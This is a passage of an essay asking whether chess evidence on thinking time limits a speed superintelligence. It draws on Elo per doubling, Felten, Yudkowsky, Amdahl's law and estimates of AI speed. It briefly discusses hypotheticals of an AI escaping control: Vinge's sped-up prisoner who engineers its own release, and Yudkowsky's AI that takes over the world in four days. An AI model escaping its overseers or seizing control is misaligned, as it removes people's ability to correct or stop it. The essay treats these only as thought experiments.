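| Got worse | Claude Opus 4 on misleading counting questions | Length of reasoning |

The chess pattern holds best where a method already works and more computation improves its results, as in weather forecasting. It fails where the solver lacks a necessary piece of knowledge or can't recognise a good answer. Whether extra time helps can therefore depend on who attempts the task. Extra time on SAT mathematics helps only students who know the method, and a large budget for an Erdős problem helped Astra but none of the other four models.

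These experiments don't rule out that more time would eventually be enough. The SAT studies stopped at twice the standard time, and GPT-5 had 132 attempts at each of the ten unsolved problems Epoch AI picked. The experiments also measured time spent answering, not learning. A student who can't solve an equation in an hour could learn how in a month, but would then have gained skill as well as time.

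## Does the chess evidence count against a speed superintelligence?

A speed superintelligence would have vastly more thinking time than a person, so measurements of what time does for chess players look like evidence about how capable it would be. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. In chess, each doubling of thinking time adds at most a fixed number of Elo points, so strength grows no faster than the logarithm of time.
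2. Other difficult thinking has similar returns.
3. A speed superintelligence differs from a human mind only in how much thinking it can do in a given time.

Conclusion: even a much faster mind would be only modestly better than a human one.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a closely related argument in January 2018, in a series of blog posts for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. He showed that the Elo rating of the best chess programs had risen in an almost straight line since the 1980s, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. His target was the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Good thought that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a more intelligent one. Felten asked what would happen if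 designing machines were like chess. Suppose machine intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T log T, only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know that it does.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* supports the steady rise in his graph. It examined the best engine ratings on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found one notable jump, in 2008, worth about four years of ordinary progress. But the graph plots ratings against calendar years, not thinking time. Felten's figures of 50 Elo points and 60% more computing power per year work out to about 74 points per doubling of computing power. Like the 73 points from Thompson and colleagues, that includes gains from better software. Speed alone probably adds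 less, and in fastgm's matches the gain shrank at every step. So the first premise, if anything, overstates the effect of speed.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already separated speed from quality in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster. To show why a stronger kind would matter more, he imagined greatly speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. In terms of time odds, the dog's equal-score factor is infinite, because no amount of extra time would let it match a human.

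The dog example shows that speed can't make up for every missing ability, but a speed superintelligence would start with human abilities, including mathematics, programming and learning from books. Vinge also imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, and he had little doubt that, over some years of its own time, the prisoner would come up with advice that happened to set it free. Three such years would be about a minute and a half for the captors.

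### Is chess typical of hard thinking?

The second premise is much weaker than the first. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong post, applies the logarithmic rule to intelligence in general and concludes that an IQ of 3000 is highly implausible. A reader replied that even within the human range, the returns to intelligence vary by task from small to exponential, and that some tasks are basically impossible below a certain level of intelligence. The evidence from exams, weather forecasts and AI models also varies.

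In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated chess as one of many growth curves. He accepted that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in Elo. But Intel's processors improved faster than its research spending grew, and human evolution shows no sign of needing ten times as long for each further brain improvement. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases and that we should model what causes each one.

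His list also shows how much software improvements can add. Deep Blue was rated around 2700 with 11.8 billion operations per second, while Deep Rybka 3, a later program, was rated 3202 with 2.4 billion. The two ratings come from different pools, so the 500-point gap is only approximate.

This weakens the sceptic's second premise but doesn't show that speed is especially valuable. The evidence from evolution and chess software is mostly about better minds rather than faster ones. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, and wrote that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". He noted that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons.

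### What counts as "modestly better"?

Several readers told Felten that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Equal Elo steps multiply a player's odds, meaning its expected score divided by its opponent's. If each doubling of time adds g points, then

odds = (time factor)^(g/120)

If each doubling of thinking time adds 70 Elo points (g = 70), it multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Ten doublings add 700 points, which gives odds of 56 to 1 and an expected score of 98%. If g were 120, each doubling of time would double the odds. The same results can therefore be described as Elo growing with the logarithm of time or as the odds growing as a power of time.

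Felten answered in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that one could define ExpElo, the exponential of Elo, which makes the same predictions and grows exponentially when Elo grows linearly. But any measure can be transformed this way, and he thought Elo was the natural one because chess officials chose it long before this debate. Sami Liedes, a reader, objected that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any numerical rating is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but he thought other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the share of wrong answers.

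Liedes's objection weakens both arguments. If the scale is a matter of choice, we can't call the improvement modest because it is a straight line in Elo, or explosive because it is a curve in ExpElo. It is safer to judge the improvement by the difference in playing strength. By Regan's benchmarks, 700 points would take a master rated 2200 past a world championship contender at 2800, a gain few people would call modest.

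### A mind a thousand times faster

Whether a thousandfold speed-up would add 700 points depends on how long the player was already thinking. Komodo 9.3 gained 766 points from eight doublings that began with games of a few seconds. Ajedrecista's fitted curve predicts only about 70 more from the next four doublings, which nobody has tested. The table compares the gains from ten doublings from three starting points.

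| Player | Time per move, before and after | Elo gained | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3, very fast games | 0.2 seconds to 3.4 minutes | 820 to 850 | 99% |
| Komodo 9.3, slow games | 50 seconds to 14 hours | 80 to 250 | 61 to 81% |
| A person, classical games | 2.5 minutes to 43 hours | 350 to 930 | 88 to 99.5% |

Only the first eight doublings in the top row were measured. The lower Komodo figures follow Ajedrecista's curve, and the higher ones assume that each doubling keeps adding 86% as much as the one before. For a person, the lower figures assume that gains keep shrinking at the rate Regan's results suggest, and the higher ones assume a constant 93 points per doubling.

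The bottom row, a thousandfold speed-up, is the closest to a speed superintelligence and the least certain. Even the low estimate of 350 points would take a grandmaster rated 2500 to about Carlsen's level. The same speed-up would take Carlsen to somewhere between 3190 and 3770. Regan puts Stockfish 16 at 3544, so the faster Carlsen might still lose to a free program, although ratings for engines and people aren't strictly comparable. In chess, then, extra speed could improve play a great deal and still help less than better software would.

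### The limits of a chess score

Chess also limits how much any improvement can raise a player's rating. Felten gives the example of an invented player, Alice, who makes a mistake on 1% of her moves. If her games last fifty moves, she plays about half of them perfectly. A perfect opponent can only draw those, so she scores at least 25% and is rated at most about 200 points below that opponent. More speed therefore couldn't gain her more than that against perfect play. (If her mistakes are independent, she plays 61% of her games perfectly, and the gap is at most about 145 points.)

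Felten cited an estimate of around 3600 for perfect play and expected engine ratings to level off within a few years. *Truth From Zero* (2017) gives a similar limit of 3500 to 3600, which is the highest rating a stronger player could reach if an engine of that time could draw just two or three games in twenty against it. Engines have since passed 3600 on some rating lists, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor. The lists use different scales, so this doesn't show that the ceiling Felten cited was wrong, but the levelling off has taken longer than he expected.

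Part of what looks like diminishing returns to thinking comes from the rules of chess, which allow draws, and this counts against the sceptic's inference. Proofs and algorithms can keep getting better without reaching an equivalent of a draw. But that doesn't guarantee large gains. Obscuro's gains shrank in Fog of War chess even though few games were drawn.

The sceptic can also reply that many useful tasks do have a ceiling. In the fourth post of his series, which appears in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for January 2018* (2018), Felten considered tasks such as recognizing images. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one W, and the error rate is e, the average value of an answer is

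R − e × (R − W)

Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time and each error costs $100. Halving the error rate is worth $5 per answer, halving it again is worth another $2.50, and removing every error is worth only $10 in total. Felten therefore thought AI's benefit would arrive in one step, soon after a system passed human accuracy. He was describing progress over the years, but the same limit applies if longer thinking removes the errors. He also said the model could understate the benefit, because better answers may make other tasks easier and people may use a service more once it improves.

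### Learning and building tools

Elo per doubling measures how much extra time helps a player whose skill stays fixed, as an engine's does during a game. A human mind changes over a long period, and one running a thousand times faster would complete ten years of study in less than four days.

With two hours on its clock in a classical game, such a mind would have the equivalent of 2,000 hours, about a working year. It could spend all of them thinking about its moves, with the gains estimated above. Or it could spend most of them writing a chess program, run it on an ordinary computer for the last few minutes, and play far better than any human. Using a program would break the rules of chess, but few other problems come with such a rule. The measurements don't include this use of time, so they probably understate what a fast mind could do.

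According to ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, AlphaZero needed only about nine hours of self-play to learn to beat the strongest programs. In July 2026 the chess journalist Frederic Friedel argued that one of today's largest supercomputers could take a system from knowing only the rules to about 4000 Elo within minutes. Nobody has tried this, and 4000 is higher than some estimates of perfect play. AlphaZero learned quickly because it used a huge amount of hardware, which isn't the same as one mind thinking faster.

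Learning may have diminishing returns too, and it needs feedback. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of every game immediately, but someone studying a disease can't find out by thought alone whether a drug works.

A deeper disagreement is about whether enough time would let a human mind understand anything. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, which Yudkowsky discusses, imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about everything thinkable, so nothing smarter is possible. If that were true, speed would eventually make up for any gap in quality. Yudkowsky doubted it, suggesting that some people probably can't understand linear algebra. Given endless time, they could follow written instructions to simulate the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann on a very long paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra themselves.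 Like Vinge's dog, this example suggests that extra time for learning helps a great deal within a mind's range and much less beyond it.

### The same work, sooner

Elo per doubling measures how much play improves when a player thinks twice as fast under the same time limit. A fast mind could also do work of the same quality in less time, and this benefit doesn't diminish, because each doubling of speed halves the time needed. A mind a thousand times faster would do an eight-hour day's work in 29 seconds and a year's work in under nine hours, even if the extra speed barely improved its chess.

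Chess players gain almost nothing by finishing early, but simultaneous matches show how speed could help. Kasparov played about 100 Elo points weaker when he had to divide his time among several masters. If he could think a thousand times faster, he could play a thousand of them at once at full strength, as long as someone moved the pieces quickly enough.

One of Felten's readers, Michael Morehouse, raised a similar point. Once a machine plays nearly perfect chess, we can make as many copies as we like, so improvement can "grow out" even after the machine itself stops getting better. Felten replied that we have no reason to make endless chess machines, and that they would hardly change human life. Morehouse answered that people would have every reason to copy a machine that was equally good at choosing investments or running an economy. Morehouse's argument seems stronger, because the value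 of a large supply of expert work depends on the kind of work, and chess is an unusually poor guide to that value.

Finishing sooner matters most when each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky argued that time is the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, because people made the discoveries in between one after another. If thinking were the only thing that took time, a mind a thousand times faster could go through a century of such steps in 37 days. Adding more people doesn't have the same effect. In 1999 Kasparov beat a "World Team" of over 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.

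The definition of speed superintelligence doesn't require a mind to be better at thinking, so a sceptic can't rule one out by saying that it only does human work sooner. The chess evidence suggests a limit on how much better its answers would be by a given deadline, but has very little bearing on the benefit of having the same answers earlier.

### Waiting for the rest of the world

A fast mind still has to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people. If waiting takes up a share w of a project and the thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

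1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster. This supports the sceptic more strongly than the chess evidence does, because it also limits the benefit of finishing sooner.

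How much faster thinking helps depends on the field. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where thinking is almost the only constraint, with particle physics and astronomy, where researchers wait to use expensive equipment. Doubling astronomers' thinking speed would mostly leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But many laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which suggests people are their main constraint.

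He adds that faster thinkers would have more reason to build faster instruments, and could learn more from existing data while they waited. But building instruments also takes time. In one of his examples, an AI takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for custom-made proteins. It would have to think almost two million times faster than we do, and would spend nearly all its time waiting, although only four days would pass for people.

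Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth across the economy to private research and development and 50% to investment in capital, such as machines and buildings. If faster minds made private research ten times as productive and nothing else changed, productivity growth would be only 1.9 times as fast. Even that estimate may be too high, because much research needs equipment and laboratories as well as researchers.

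### Fifty years of research in one year

A thought experiment from 2025 tries to put a value on speed in AI research itself. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare invented companies that have the same total computation but different amounts of time to use it:

| Company | Time available | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 week | 500 million |
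| Ordinary | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company's researchers are AI systems that think fifty times as fast as people, so a calendar year feels like fifty years to them. The ordinary company's 10 million chips would seem to them to run fifty times slower, as if there were only 200,000 of them. The slow company has fewer researchers than the ordinary one, and they have less time to work, so chips seem faster to them. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects the slow company to make much less progress than the ordinary one should expect the automated company to make much more. Anyone who thinks the slow company would do about as well as the ordinary one should think that speed adds little.

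The argument has some force, because it is hard to believe that a company could do a year's research in a week just by having more chips. But today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, and a training run that normally takes months can't always finish in days on more hardware. These problems would hold the slow company back without giving the automated one an equal advantage.

Experiments may also limit how fast research can go. In the discussion at *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), one side points out that the computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and that research kept advancing throughout. A critic replies that progress depends on the number of experiments run near the largest scale of the day, which didn't grow in the same way. If so, faster researchers would soon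 run out of results to think about. By Amdahl's law, if they spent 20% of a project waiting for experiments, thinking fifty times as fast would speed the project up only 4.6 times.

### How fast do AI systems think?

Even a large return to speed matters only if AI systems are much faster than people. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil calls it misleading to compare the clock speeds of chips with the firing rates of neurons. Chips run at about a billion cycles per second and neurons fire up to about a hundred times per second, which would make AI seem ten million times faster. For the chips and models of about 2024, he estimated that one efficient matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model needs some 200 of them in sequence for each token, so it takes about 20 milliseconds per token and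 can write about 50 tokens per second.

That is still about 20 words per second, compared with perhaps one for a fast typist. Another participant calculated that 50 tokens per second would produce 18,000 lines of code in an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. Erdil answered that these comparisons ignore quality. If we counted only words, a program producing random text would be the fastest thinker. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a difficult task because it got further.

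In chess, a machine was once as good as the best people but slower. In 1997 Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, matched Kasparov, while programs on home computers played at about 2400 to 2500. Erdil argued that those programs could have played at Kasparov's level given orders of magnitude more time than he had. Results for old engines roughly support this. Closing a 400-point gap would take about 50 times as much thinking time if each doubling added 70 points, and over 2,000 times as much at the 36 points that Hippke estimated for Rebel.

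Another participant doubted that those programs could have made good use of so much time, partly because home computers had very little memory. He added that people had historically gained more than engines from the extra time in correspondence games, where both sides have days per move. Erdil's case was different because he was giving extra time only to the engine. But if the claim about correspondence games is right, the gains from thinking longer depend on how a mind searches, and curves from old engines may understate what a person would gain.

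The first AI to match people at a difficult task may therefore work more slowly than they do, and may need years of hardware and software improvements to overtake them, as chess programs on home computers did.

One participant expected future AI to work 10 to 100 times faster than humans at tasks such as founding a company, except when it has to wait for other people. That is 3.3 to 6.6 doublings, far fewer than the 23 implied by comparing the speed of electronic components with that of neurons. Under the assumptions used in the table of thousandfold speed-ups, a person playing classical chess would gain roughly 180 to 310 Elo from thinking ten times faster, and 290 to 620 from thinking a hundred times faster.
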